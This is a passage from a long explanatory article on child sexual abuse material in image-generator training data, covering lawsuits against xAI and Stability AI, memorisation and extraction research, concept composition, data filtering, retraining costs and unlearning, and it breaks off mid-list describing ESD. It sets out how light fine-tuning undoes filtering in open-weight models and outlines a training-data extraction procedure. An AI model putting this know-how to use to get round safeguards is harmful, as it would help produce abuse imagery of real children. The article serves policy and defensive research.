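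The alleged new images of the plaintiff don't prove that Grok trained on her pictures either. She also alleges that xAI designed Grok to alter real photographs of identifiable people, so a user who already had a picture of her could have uploaded it and asked for changes. Grok could then have produced her likeness without training on it. CyberScoop reports a further claim that the known hashes of her images have turned up in deepfakes made with Grok. An exact match of a cryptographic hash would point to a copy of the original file, because a newly generated picture would have a different hash. A perceptual match could come from a lightly edited copy. Neither match would show what the model had trained on, but the training records would, and the plaintiff may be able to obtain them if the case goes ahead.

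xAI does not appear to have answered the training claim in public. Its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to AFP, and xAI did not reply to CyberScoop. In January, before the lawsuit, Elon Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. When Oregon and Virginia sued over Grok's output in November, the company told Silverman that sexual content involving minors has no place on X or in Grok. It blamed users who had worked to get around its safeguards, and said that classifiers check every prompt and every finished image. In another case, against users it accuses of misusing Grok, xAI said that it had made more than 73,000 reports to NCMEC in 2026, which led to at least 244 arrests, according to Tech Times UK. None of this concerns what Grok trained on.

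Jane Doe 1 is suing under Masha's Law, which lets victims of federal child pornography offences recover at least $150,000 per violation. She also wants the court to order xAI to destroy any illegal material it holds. Such an order would clearly cover stored images, but it would cover Grok's weights only if the court accepted that weights can be illegal material or found another ground for deleting a model, as American regulators have done in privacy cases.

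An older case raises the same issue for open-weight models. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI earlier in the year over sexual images that they say someone made of them with its tools. Two more plaintiffs, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, joined in July, and the complaint now also names Stability AI (Michigan Public, 2026). Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, alleges that Stability AI trained its open-weight models on CSAM and released them without adequate safeguards, and that other companies then built "nudify" apps on them. Stability AI has maintained since 2023 that it trained on a filtered part of LAION-5B. The claim against Stability AI has more public evidence behind it than the one against xAI, because outsiders could audit LAION-5B. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the images Stability AI used included abuse images, and that training on them contributed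 to the harm.

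## What does a model learn from a few thousand abuse images among billions?

It is hard to establish whether training on abuse images contributed to a model's later misuse, because such images can affect a model in more than one way. The model may memorise and reproduce particular pictures, or its output may shift in general, for example towards sexual content. But a model can also produce CSAM through composition, which means joining concepts it learned from separate, legal pictures. Deleting the abuse images does not prevent composition, so any repair has to take it into account.

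### Why models can copy but mostly don't

An image generator that minimised its training error perfectly would only make copies. Suppose a dataset has $N$ different pictures $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and picture $x_i$ appears $m_i$ times. Given a noisy picture $y$ with noise level $\sigma$, the guess at the clean picture with the lowest average error is

$$D_\sigma(y) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \, e^{-\lVert y - x_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2} \, x_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_j \, e^{-\lVert y - x_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}}$$

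This is a weighted average of the training pictures. A picture gets more weight if it resembles $y$ or has many copies. As the noise falls, nearly all the weight goes to a single training picture, and the process ends with a copy of it.

Developers stop training real networks long before the networks reach this minimum. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues trained small networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale photographs of faces. The networks produced good faces after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the size of the set. They began copying photographs only after about 300 steps per photograph in the set, so a set ten times larger delayed copying tenfold. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) also reports that the delay grows roughly in proportion to the size of the set.

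A developer training on billions of pictures would normally stop long before the model began to copy pictures that appear only once. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) therefore consider it largely settled why large models don't memorise. They think the open question is what a model learns before copying begins. For contaminated models, this second question is more important, since a model can learn from a picture without being able to reproduce it.

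A model is more likely to memorise individual images when its dataset is small. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a very simple network on five photographs of faces, and it stored the photographs themselves in its weights. When they used 10,000 photographs, it learned general features of faces instead. They also argue that a single model can memorise where its data is scarce or repetitive and generalise where it is plentiful. A model fine-tuned on a few pictures of one child is therefore much more likely to reproduce them than a base model is to reproduce one picture among billions.

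### Why repeated pictures are most at risk

*From Modes to Memories* (López Amado, Fumero and Locatello, 2026), the clearest recent test of repetition, compares a network trained with repeated pictures to one trained without them. The pictures came from a standard collection of small photographs, 64 of which were repeated between 2 and 800 times. Of 50,000 pictures generated by the network trained with repeats, 16,605 were copies of a repeated photograph.

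They also measured how strongly each network had memorized a picture by feeding the network's output back into it and finding the highest noise level at which it kept returning the same picture. This level was typically 0.14 for photographs that appeared once, about the same as for photographs the network had never trained on, and above 1 for those that appeared eight times or more. In the comparison network, which had trained on the same photographs without repeats, it was between 0.12 and 0.27 for all of them, so the difference was caused by the repetition and not by the photographs themselves.

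In a second experiment, López Amado and colleagues added pictures to a training set of 10,000. An added picture appeared among 100,000 outputs only if the set contained about eight copies of it. But the network sometimes retained a very unusual picture, such as a coloured digit among photographs, after training on a single copy, even though ordinary sampling never produced it.

Neither result gives a threshold for LAION-5B. Eight copies among 10,000 pictures are a far larger share than eight among billions, and in the first experiment the repeated photographs made up roughly a fifth of the training set. Abuse images are also probably less isolated in a web dataset than digits are among photographs, because the dataset contains so much adult pornography.

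### The 2023 extraction study

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tested an early version of Stable Diffusion for copying, using ordinary web pictures:

1. They compared the embeddings of the model's 160 million training pictures to find near-duplicates, and chose the 350,000 pictures with the most copies.
2. They used the caption of each chosen picture as a prompt 500 times, which produced 175 million images.
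3. They flagged a caption if at least ten of its 500 images were nearly identical despite different starting noise, which suggests a memorised picture.
4. They compared the flagged images with the training pictures.

The model had copied 94 training pictures by a numerical measure of distance, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109. That is about one in 3,200 of the pictures tested, which were the ones most likely to be memorised. Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, or about one picture in a million. The main subject was a recognisable person in 58% of the copied pictures.

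The study also tried to extract the 10,000 most unusual pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and got none. Google's Imagen, a larger model, reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training pictures and three of 500 unusual ones that appeared only once. The 23 in 1,000 isn't directly comparable with Stable Diffusion's rate, because the 1,000 most duplicated pictures are a more extreme selection than the 350,000 most duplicated. But Imagen's copying of unique pictures shows that a model may still reproduce a picture that has few copies in the training data.

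In the part of Thiel's audit where he counted repeats, no abuse image appeared more than eight times, far fewer than the 100 copies typical of the pictures recovered in the extraction study. Early Stable Diffusion therefore seems unlikely to be able to reproduce any particular abuse image from LAION-5B almost exactly. This can't be ruled out, because the audit covered only a small part of the dataset and the extraction study made only 500 attempts per caption.

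Captions also affect copying. Somepalli et al. (2023), in *Understanding Data Replication in Diffusion Models*, found that text-to-image models copied pictures when both the picture and its caption were repeated. Repeating the picture alone either made no difference or reduced copying. This is consistent with the 2026 experiments, whose networks had no captions. It suggests that when an abuse image appears on several sites under different captions, a model is less likely to copy it than the number of copies implies.

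### Partial copies and likenesses

Developers can reduce copying by removing duplicate images before training. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that near-exact copies are much rarer in newer models trained on deduplicated data. But *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) found that such models still produce partial copies, which keep most of a training picture and change the rest. A partial copy of an abuse image could still show an identifiable child.

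A model may also reproduce a person's likeness without copying any picture of them. Nasr and colleagues got a recognisable picture of Barack Obama from Stable Diffusion that was not close to any training picture, so they didn't count it as memorised. Thiel is concerned about the same effect for victims, and told 404 Media that repeated images make it possible for a model's output to resemble real people in the training data. Obama is an extreme case because a huge number of captioned pictures of him are online. Far fewer exist of victims, though LAION-5B did contain clusters of related images of some of them.

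Failing to get a copy of a picture out of a model is weak evidence that the model has not memorised it. Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) point out in *SolidMark* that a model's randomness can make a memorised picture hard to produce, even for someone who knows its caption. They add a grey border of random brightness to each training picture, then give the trained model the picture without its border and have it fill the border in. Because the brightness is unrelated to the picture, a model that repeatedly gets it right must have memorised the picture. The borders have to be added before training, so the method can't show what Stable Diffusion memorised from LAION-5B.

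### A general shift in the output

Even if a model copies none of its training images, they affect what it tends to produce. Thiel told Hendrix that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 are strongly biased towards sexualising women, and that some don't reliably show a woman clothed even when the user asks. Legal pornography is probably the main cause, because LAION-5B contained far more of it than abuse images.

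The training error is an average over all the pictures, so 2,236 abuse images among 5.85 billion account for less than a millionth of it. Their effect on a model that responds to text can be larger than this share suggests, because a caption makes some training pictures matter more than others. López Amado and colleagues show that, for an ideal denoiser, this works in the same way as adding copies of those pictures. If only a few thousand pictures in the dataset are relevant to a prompt, a few hundred abuse images among them could noticeably change the result. Nobody knows how many relevant pictures there are or how much the abuse images change the output.

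### How a model combines what it learned separately

Six months before the Stanford audit, *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023) reported that people were already using open models to produce CSAM. The usual explanation then was composition. 404 Media notes that researchers had supposed the models were combining adult pornography with ordinary pictures of children.

Image generators are designed to make such combinations. A dataset can't contain every object in every colour, place and style, so a useful model has to learn these features in a form it can recombine. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) gives a harmless example, a generated image of a cow jumping over a candlestick. Only two captions in the model's training set mentioned both a cow and a candlestick, and neither described that scene.

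In a controlled experiment reported in *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) trained models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people in glasses, with no picture that showed both. The models could still generate blond people in glasses once they had trained on enough pictures of each kind.

Models have a limited ability to combine learned concepts in new ways. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on simple shapes to control exactly which combinations appeared. Models trained on many different combinations, with few examples of each, handled new combinations better than models trained on many examples of a few. The models were poor at going beyond the range of their data. After training on pictures of two to seven circles, they drew the right number outside that range only about half the time.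 Web-scale datasets contain a huge variety of people and scenes, which on this evidence is close to ideal for learning to combine concepts.

Creţu and colleagues argue that removing only CSAM from the training data is not enough, because a model may learn about children and about sexual conduct from separate, legal images and combine the two. To prevent this by filtering, a developer would have to remove all images of one or the other. The researchers tested removing images of children.

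Abuse images in the training data still matter despite composition, because they may make the output more realistic or make illegal images easier to obtain. Thiel's report says that the number of abuse images found doesn't necessarily mean that they drastically influence the output beyond what composition already allows, but that their presence "likely does still exert influence". It adds that repeated copies are a particular problem because they reinforce the images of specific victims. Some coverage of the audit implied a stronger claim. The audit established that the images were in the dataset, but it could not measure their effect on a model.

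### The missing experiment

The direct way to measure the effect would be to train the same model twice, once with the abuse images and once without, and compare the results. No published experiment has done this. López Amado and colleagues' comparison of networks with and without repeated photographs shows what the design would look like, but there are several obstacles to running the same experiment with abuse images.

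Almost nobody could legally run this experiment. According to Kale and colleagues, reporting hotlines and the police in the United States can train a model on CSAM, but only the police can also generate it, which a full comparison would require. They add that police forces may lack the money or expertise. Even with legal permission, it would be hard to justify using pictures of real victims to build a model that might produce more of them.

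The original training set can't be fully reconstructed, because many of its links are dead. Thiel called what the early models had trained on "a bit of a black box".

Comparing one pair of models might not be enough. Sethi and colleagues trained ten models to rotate an arrow, changing only the random starting conditions. Four could handle every angle outside the training range, and three failed badly. If a few thousand images have a small effect, experimenters would need many models to distinguish it from chance. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues put the cost of training a single large image generator in the millions of dollars.

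Researchers could avoid the legal obstacles by using harmless substitute images. They could train some models with a few thousand pictures of a rare combination of common things, train others with none, and compare how easily the models produce that combination. Kale and colleagues recommend using substitute data to study the effect of partial cleaning, which they list as an open problem, including whether removing 99.9% of the abuse images would be enough. Such a study could estimate how much a few thousand pictures matter in general, but it couldn't show exactly what the abuse images did to Stable Diffusion.

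### The harm to the people in the pictures

Victims have reason to object to the use of their images even if it makes no measurable difference to a model. Sexton of the IWF told 404 Media that victims would not have expected a machine to learn from their abuse to make other images. He said removing a victim's images from anywhere on the internet, including datasets, matters enormously to them. Lloyd Richardson of C3P thought victims would be disgusted but not necessarily surprised, since they have lived for years with their images circulating while companies neglected reasonable technical measures.

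Thiel rejects the defence, which a developer might offer, that a dataset drawn from the web will inevitably include some abuse images, because training uses those images. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a review of the harms, likewise lists training on CSAM among the ways AI can victimise real children again.

Even if nothing of a victim's picture can be recovered from the model, a company has still used a record of a child's abuse to make a product without the victim's consent, and the victim may have to live with knowing it. There may be no further harm if harm means only new images or new viewers. But it is reasonable to object to the use itself, and no test of the model's output could answer that objection.

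A model's ability to generate abuse images causes separate harms, including to children who were never in the training data. According to Thorn's analysis, in Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse*, these models make victims harder to identify, victimise people again and lower the barriers to abuse. Richardson described how offenders can fine-tune an open model on an existing victim's images to make new ones, even if the victim is now an adult. Thiel told Hendrix of at least five recent cases in which people had apparently used models derived from Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of schoolchildren from ordinary photographs.

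The two kinds of harm call for different remedies. Deleting the abuse images and training a new model without them would end their use, but the new model might still produce CSAM by composition. Blocking all such output would protect other children, but the company would still be using a model built partly from the victims' images. Kale and colleagues recommend that AI companies ask survivors what they think of partial data cleaning, since survivors may object to leaving in even a few images that have no measurable effect on the model.

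## Does retraining on filtered data solve the problem?

Training a new model on data without the abuse images is the only repair that is certain to remove their influence. Call the original dataset $D$ and the illegal images in it $S$. The new weights are

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \text{Train}(D \setminus S)$$

where $D \setminus S$ means everything in $D$ except $S$. The images play no part in this calculation, so they can't have affected the result. The developer doesn't have to work out what the old model learned from them or test the new one for traces. Every cheaper repair starts from the old weights, which the images did affect, and has to estimate what to undo.

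The guarantee covers only the images that somebody found, so the cleaned data may still contain unreported abuse images. It also covers only the parts of the model that the developer retrains. If the developer reuses a ready-made text encoder, the new model keeps whatever that encoder learned. Training images produced by an older generator may also pass on some of what that generator learned. *MONET*, the filtered dataset of 2026, includes some synthetic images.

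### What a new model costs

Developers measure training in GPU-hours, each of which is an hour's work by one graphics processor. Creţu and colleagues write that the first Stable Diffusion models took tens of thousands of GPU-hours on hundreds of processors, while the model card for version 1.4 lists 150,000. For a recent rental price, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, assume $4 an hour for an H100, a common processor for this work. At that price, the higher figure comes to

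$$150{,}000 \times \$4 = \$600{,}000$$

This is probably too high, because the original training ran on an older chip that rents for less, and an H100 would need fewer hours.

Training has also become much more efficient. *Stretching Each Dollar* (2024) describes training a 1.16-billion-parameter model, about the size of early Stable Diffusion, on 37 million images in 2.6 days with eight H100s. The training cost $1,890, compared with $28,400 for the best earlier low-cost method. *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025) mentions another method that matched Stable Diffusion's performance with a hundredth of the GPU-hours. A hundredth of the model card's figure would be 1,500 hours, or $6,000.

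A university laboratory could now train a replacement of similar quality for a model like early Stable Diffusion, although researchers who work on unlearning often dismiss retraining. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), for example, calls it computationally prohibitive. That may still be true for the largest current generators, whose developers seldom publish what they spend. Even after retraining, if C3P next year identifies an abuse image that was in the cleaned data, removing its influence takes another full training run.

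### Is removing the abuse images enough?

A model trained without any abuse images may still be able to produce CSAM by combining concepts it learned from other images. The best evidence on how much it helps to remove harmful images comes from *No Safe Dose*, by Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026). They trained the same image generator several times on up to eight million legal pictures, varying the share that a classifier had marked as unsafe. "Unsafe" covered nine categories, including violence, nudity and hate. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of them meant to elicit unsafe pictures.

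Friedrich and colleagues trained image models on data with different shares of unsafe pictures. When 9.6% of the training pictures were unsafe, 26.4% of the output was unsafe. With 1.2% the rate was 20.6%, and with none it was still 16.6%. The researchers then removed every picture that any of four classifiers had flagged, and the model trained on the rest had a rate of 13.6%. Too few unsafe pictures can have remained to explain this rate. The researchers think the model combines parts it learned from safe pictures into unsafe ones.

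Friedrich and colleagues also found that the share of unsafe pictures in the training data mattered, not their number. Known abuse images made up less than a millionth of LAION-5B, so removing them would hardly have changed the rate they measured. But that rate combines nine categories, so it could miss a shift in one rare kind of picture. The researchers stress that they did not and could not train on illegal material.

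Thorn and All Tech Is Human, another American non-profit, have published guidance that takes composition into account. Besides removing CSAM, it recommends keeping pictures of children apart from adult sexual content, so that no model is trained on both. Developers can do this by removing either one. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* lists training on both kinds of picture as one reason Stable Diffusion 1.5 is unusually risky.

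Ten companies committed to the guidance's principles at its launch in 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke joined later. Runway, which released Stable Diffusion 1.5, is not on Thorn's list. The principles are broad, and outsiders can't check how any of the companies separates its data.

### Finding the children

Creţu and colleagues ran the first thorough test of the recommendation. They chose to remove images of children from the training data because "person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". An earlier group had removed all images of people, and its model could not generate people, which is safe but far too drastic for a general product.

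They compared more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children in pictures. Some estimated age from faces, some searched captions for keywords, and others used a model that can interpret pictures. On a sample from CC3M, a public dataset of captioned web pictures, the best caption-only method found 58.8% of the pictures with children, and the best picture-only method found 87.9%. Combining the two gave the 93.9% mentioned earlier, with its 35% rate of false alarms.

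Finding the pictures of children in a training set is expensive. For LAION-Face, a collection of web pictures with human faces, the most accurate method would have taken 11,920 days and cost $23,400 in fees. The researchers instead used a method that found 87.3% of the children and took nine days on eight GPUs. That is 1,728 GPU-hours, compared with 480 for training a model on the same collection. At this rate, filtering LAION's 2.32 billion English-captioned pictures would take about 117,000 GPU-hours and cost about $470,000, nearly as much as the original Stable Diffusion training at the same hourly price. Checking hashes against a list of known abuse images costs almost nothing by comparison.

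### A child wearing glasses

The researchers then trained image generators from scratch, one on each full dataset and one on each filtered version. They kept everything else the same, including the random starting weights and the order of the pictures, so any difference between the two models in a pair came from the filter.

Nobody could lawfully test whether these models produce CSAM, so the team chose a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. The filter had removed most images of children but left many of adults in glasses. If the filtered model could still generate a child wearing glasses, it had combined the two concepts. Paid raters, who did not know the purpose of the study, judged how confident they were that each picture showed a child wearing glasses, and the team counted a picture as a success if a rater was at least slightly confident.

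Let $r$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that all of $n$ attempts fail is $(1-r)^n$, so someone who wants at least a 95% chance of one success needs the smallest $n$ for which

$$1-(1-r)^n \ge 0.95$$

For the filtered CC3M model the answer was 12 attempts, which corresponds to a success rate of about 0.23:

$$1-0.77^{11} \approx 0.944, \qquad 1-0.77^{12} \approx 0.957$$

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
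|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share of all pictures removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Pictures of children left (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Attempts needed after filtering | 12 | 9 |
| Average apparent age, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered model | 15.0 | 15.4 |

Twelve attempts is only a few more than the unfiltered model needed, and an automated search for better prompts reduced the numbers further, to nine and seven. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer might want success to take about 20 years. At five seconds per picture, that is about 126 million attempts, and $r$ would have to be around one in 40 million.

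Creţu and colleagues take the lower figure for LAION-Face as a sign that filtering protects less as datasets grow. They may be right, but the filtering was also weaker for LAION-Face. Children remained in about 2% of its filtered pictures, compared with 0.6% for CC3M, so the experiment can't separate the effect of dataset size from that of weaker filtering.

Filtering made the children in the models' pictures look seven to eight years older, after allowing for differences in style and quality. The age difference gives no legal protection, since a sexual image of a 15-year-old is also CSAM. But it suggests that some of the pictures counted as successes showed people close to adulthood, whom another rater might have called adults. The figures of 12 and 9 may therefore somewhat overstate how easily a filtered model produces a picture of a child.

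A filter like this adds a little protection to a closed model, on top of the company's other controls, but it added almost none to models with open weights because light fine-tuning largely undid its effect. Filtering also made no measurable difference to models that the researchers had adapted to depict one particular child.

### Would a perfect filter do better?

The team tested this with a Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training. The model had certainly never seen the character, so they treated it as a model with the character perfectly filtered out. None of their prompts produced the character before fine-tuning, but afterwards 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses.

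The test used a cartoon animal with one fixed appearance, which is much simpler to learn than children in general, and a single researcher judged the pictures. But a model trained without pictures of children still learns a great deal about people from pictures of adults, which should make children easier to add. The test therefore supports Creţu and colleagues' conclusion that better detectors won't make filtering reliable for open-weight models. A better filter could still help a closed model, whose users can't fine-tune it unless the company lets them.

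### Side effects and the limits of the stand-in

Removing images of children from the training data also removes whatever tends to appear with them. The filtered LAION-Face model had more trouble producing playgrounds, probably because nearly every playground picture with a face in it shows a child. The filtered CC3M model did not, because more than half of the images in that dataset show no people. Both filtered models made mothers look older, and the LAION-Face model produced paintings and other stylised pictures of women more often than the unfiltered version did. A more precise filter fixed some of these problems but caused others. The standard measure of overall picture quality hardly changed, so an average of this kind is a poor guide to how well a model depicts particular subjects.

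Using a larger dataset should make it easier for models to generate images of playgrounds and mothers again, because more pictures of them remain after filtering, but it won't correct a bias in which pictures the filter removes.

How well the results carry over to CSAM depends on how well glasses stand in for sexual content. Glasses leave most of a person unchanged, while sexual content involves bodies and poses, which may be harder for a model to combine with its concept of children. Creţu and colleagues' models were also small, producing pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, and their test covered only pictures with faces. But commercial models train on far more data and are better at combining concepts. The experiment shows that a leaky filter doesn't stop a model from combining two ordinary concepts, but the figure of 12 attempts can't be taken as an estimate for CSAM.

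### Removing sexual content instead

The other way to follow the recommendation is to keep images of children and remove sexual content. Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion 2, a year before the Stanford audit and for more general reasons. According to the model cards, the training data for version 2.0, released in November 2022, excluded pictures with a $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ score above 0.1. Stability AI later said that this had also removed many harmless pictures of people, and users complained about the results. Two weeks after releasing version 2.0, the company released version 2.1, which it had trained further with a cutoff of 0.98.

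Most of the known abuse images in LAION-5B scored above 0.99, so either cutoff would have excluded most of them, although nobody knew at the time that they were there. The filter was less successful at preventing sexual output. Creţu and colleagues cite two later studies in which the Stable Diffusion 2 models still produced sexually explicit pictures. The older versions also remained available.

Friedrich and colleagues' results suggest that a thorough filter for sexual content is still worth having. Of their nine categories, nudity and sexual content depended most on the training data, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relation to it. A model apparently needs examples of naked bodies to learn what they look like, but can put together a humiliating scene from ordinary things. They also found no loss of quality on three standard measures. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* objects that filtering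 discards so much data that pictures get worse, but this seems to depend on how much the developer removes. LAION's classifier considered 3% of its pictures unsafe, whereas Creţu and colleagues' filter took out 27%.

Further training weakens the benefit of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their cleanest model on a small set of attractive pictures, all rated safe by four classifiers, and its unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They attribute the rise to the model getting better at drawing everything, including unsafe scenes. A developer who fine-tunes a filtered model to produce more attractive images may therefore lose some of the protection without meaning to.

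### Models trained on licensed data

Some developers avoid the open web and buy or license their pictures. Adobe trained its Firefly generator mainly on its own stock archive. Contributors must supply a signed release for every recognisable person, from a parent or guardian if the person is a minor, and stock agencies generally refuse pornography. These rules make abuse images very unlikely. They also largely keep sexual content out of an archive that includes many ordinary pictures of children, so the developer doesn't need a child detector to separate the two.

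However, licensed archives are not completely separate from the web. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of Firefly's training images came from AI generators, including Midjourney. Firefly could have learned indirectly from the scraped pictures used to train those generators, though any trace of a particular abuse image would be extremely faint.

*MONET* differs from a licensed archive: its open licence lets anyone use the dataset, but much of the data comes from the web. Its makers started with 2.9 billion image-text pairs and kept 103.8 million after filtering and removing duplicates. They trained a four-billion-parameter model only on those pairs, and it got competitive scores on two tests of how well pictures match their prompts. This is evidence that a developer can discard more than 96% of its raw data and still train a good model.

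A smaller dataset is also easier to check. *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* describes training on ImageNet, a standard research collection of about 1.3 million pictures, with new captions and altered copies to add variety. At one second per picture, a person could look through it in about nine working weeks, compared with 781 years for LAION-5B. But models trained on fewer pictures start copying them sooner.

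### Why did filtering protect text models?

Research on text models has been more encouraging. These models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training, so *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats the choice of pretraining data as a promising way to protect open-weight models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*, using knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training, because a keyword search cleared most documents and only the rest went to a classifier.

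The filtered models showed little knowledge of the removed subject and did as well as the others on everything else. Even after the researchers fine-tuned them on up to 305 million tokens (word fragments) of text about the subject, over 10,000 steps, they remained well behind the unfiltered model on that subject. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

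This seems to contradict Creţu and colleagues, who concluded that filtering gave open-weight models no protection. The difference is partly in what counts as resistance. Maiwald and colleagues calculated that a fine-tuning run like O'Brien's takes about ten hours on one high-end processor and costs around $50, if suitable text is available. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. Their filter raised the cost of retraining far more than the alternatives did, but the cost was still low.

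A second difference is what the filters removed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small number of documents. It works less well for general tendencies such as toxic language, where other groups' results were disappointing. Pictures of children fit neither category. A text model can't guess a laboratory finding it has never read, but an image model can combine familiar parts into a new scene, and it can learn most of those parts from pictures of adults. The effect of harmless fine-tuning fits this explanation. O'Brien's models learned nothing about the removed subject from unrelated text, while Friedrich's image model became less safe after training on safe pictures.

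The most important difference is probably the supply of data for retraining. Ordinary photographs of children are plentiful, but the specialised collection that O'Brien's team used cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions. The team expects the difficulty of obtaining such data to be a real obstacle for attackers.

Maiwald and colleagues' own experiment supports this. They removed virus proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, the kind of technical knowledge that filtering ought to protect. The removed sequences were easy to obtain, and fine-tuning on them restored the lost ability for at most about $80, though the price rose with the size of the model. If the same were true of image generators, filtering would protect large models better than the small ones that Creţu and colleagues could afford to train, but nobody seems to have tested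 this.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering by alternating ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at a chosen subject, in their case medicine. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained only on filtered text. If that factor carried over to the $50 run, the price would be about $1,000, which still wouldn't stop a determined person. The method also needs examples of what it suppresses. Kale and colleagues point out that many defences against harmful fine-tuning need such examples, and that developers can't lawfully use CSAM for this. Developers could suppress legal adult sexual content instead.

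*Pristine Models* (2026) keeps the unwanted pictures in the training data instead of filtering them out. It trains an image generator so that general visual knowledge from those pictures stays in one part of the model and the unwanted concepts end up in another, which the developer can remove. This is meant to preserve useful information that would be lost by training on safe data alone. The paper tests the method on concepts such as celebrities and weapons. Developers could try it with legal sexual content, but using it on CSAM would mean deliberately training on images of abuse, which is illegal and which victims object to.

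## Can unlearning remove what a trained model has learned?

Machine unlearning adjusts a trained model's weights to undo what the model learned from chosen data. Some methods don't need the original training set, so more people can use them than can retrain a model. This is useful because, as Kale and colleagues point out, the person who discovers contamination may not work for the developer and may have difficulty getting the developer to retrain the model.

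### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training involves chance. The weights start at random values and the pictures arrive in random order, so two runs on the same data give two different models. An unlearned model therefore can't be expected to have exactly the same weights as a retrained one. The strictest workable standard is exact unlearning, in which both procedures produce any given set of weights with the same probability. If $D$ is the dataset and $S$ the images to forget, then

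$$\text{Unlearn}(\text{Train}(D), S) \overset{d}{=} \text{Train}(D \setminus S)$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". No test of the weights or the output could then tell, better than chance, which procedure had produced the model.

Approximate unlearning asks only for something close to this. One formal version requires that, for every set $W$ of possible weights,

$$P[\text{Unlearn}(\text{Train}(D), S) \in W] \le e^{\kappa}\, P[\text{Train}(D \setminus S) \in W] + \delta$$

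and that the same holds with the two sides swapped. If $\kappa$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the unlearning is exact, and larger values allow a bigger difference. Such a bound is very hard to prove for a network with a billion weights. Researchers who work on image generators usually rely on tests instead. They check whether the model still reproduces the chosen images and whether its other pictures still look good.

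Kale and colleagues write that CSAM requires exact unlearning, which guarantees that the images have no effect on the model's output. That is the right standard for victims who object to the use of their pictures, because even a small remaining influence means the pictures are still being used. Exact unlearning does less to prevent new abuse images, because a model can also produce them by combining concepts it learned from other images.

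Developers can prepare for exact unlearning before they train. *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues, 2025) mentions methods that train several models on separate parts of the dataset, called shards, and use the models together. If an illegal image turns up, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. This would not have helped much with the first cleaning of LAION-5B. If the 2,236 suspect links were spread at random over 100 shards, each shard would contain about 22 of them, and the developer would have to retrain every model. But if a child-protection body later identified one more image, the developer would retrain only the models whose shards held a copy, and each would take about a hundredth of the computation needed to retrain them all. The drawback is that each model learns from less data. It is too late to use this approach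 for early Stable Diffusion, which was trained with a single denoising network.

### Removing images or suppressing a concept

Unlearning can mean two things for an image generator. *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) defines data unlearning as removing specific training examples, for instance when someone asks a company to delete images of their face. Concept unlearning, also called concept erasure, stops a model from producing a whole category of images, such as nudity or violence.

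Data unlearning is judged against a clear standard, a model retrained without the images. Alberti and colleagues' definition even allows the unlearned model to produce one of the forgotten pictures if it could have arrived at that picture from the remaining data. Concept erasure makes no such exception because it is meant to keep the category out of the output, whatever data the model learned it from.

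Neither kind fully repairs a contaminated model, since data unlearning leaves composition possible and concept erasure leaves the victims' pictures in use.

### Training a model to steer away from a concept

The best-known erasure method comes from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* by Gandikota and colleagues (2023), and later papers call it ESD. It needs the name of the concept but no pictures of it. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes the training roughly as follows:

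1. The developer copies the model and freezes the original, so that only the copy changes.
2. The program takes a partly noisy picture $x$ at noise level $t$, which it gets from the copy.
3. The frozen original guesses the noise in this picture twice, once with the concept $c$ as its prompt and once with no prompt.
4. The program combines the two guesses into a target. It then adjusts the copy so that the copy's own guess, when it is given the concept as a prompt, moves towards that target:

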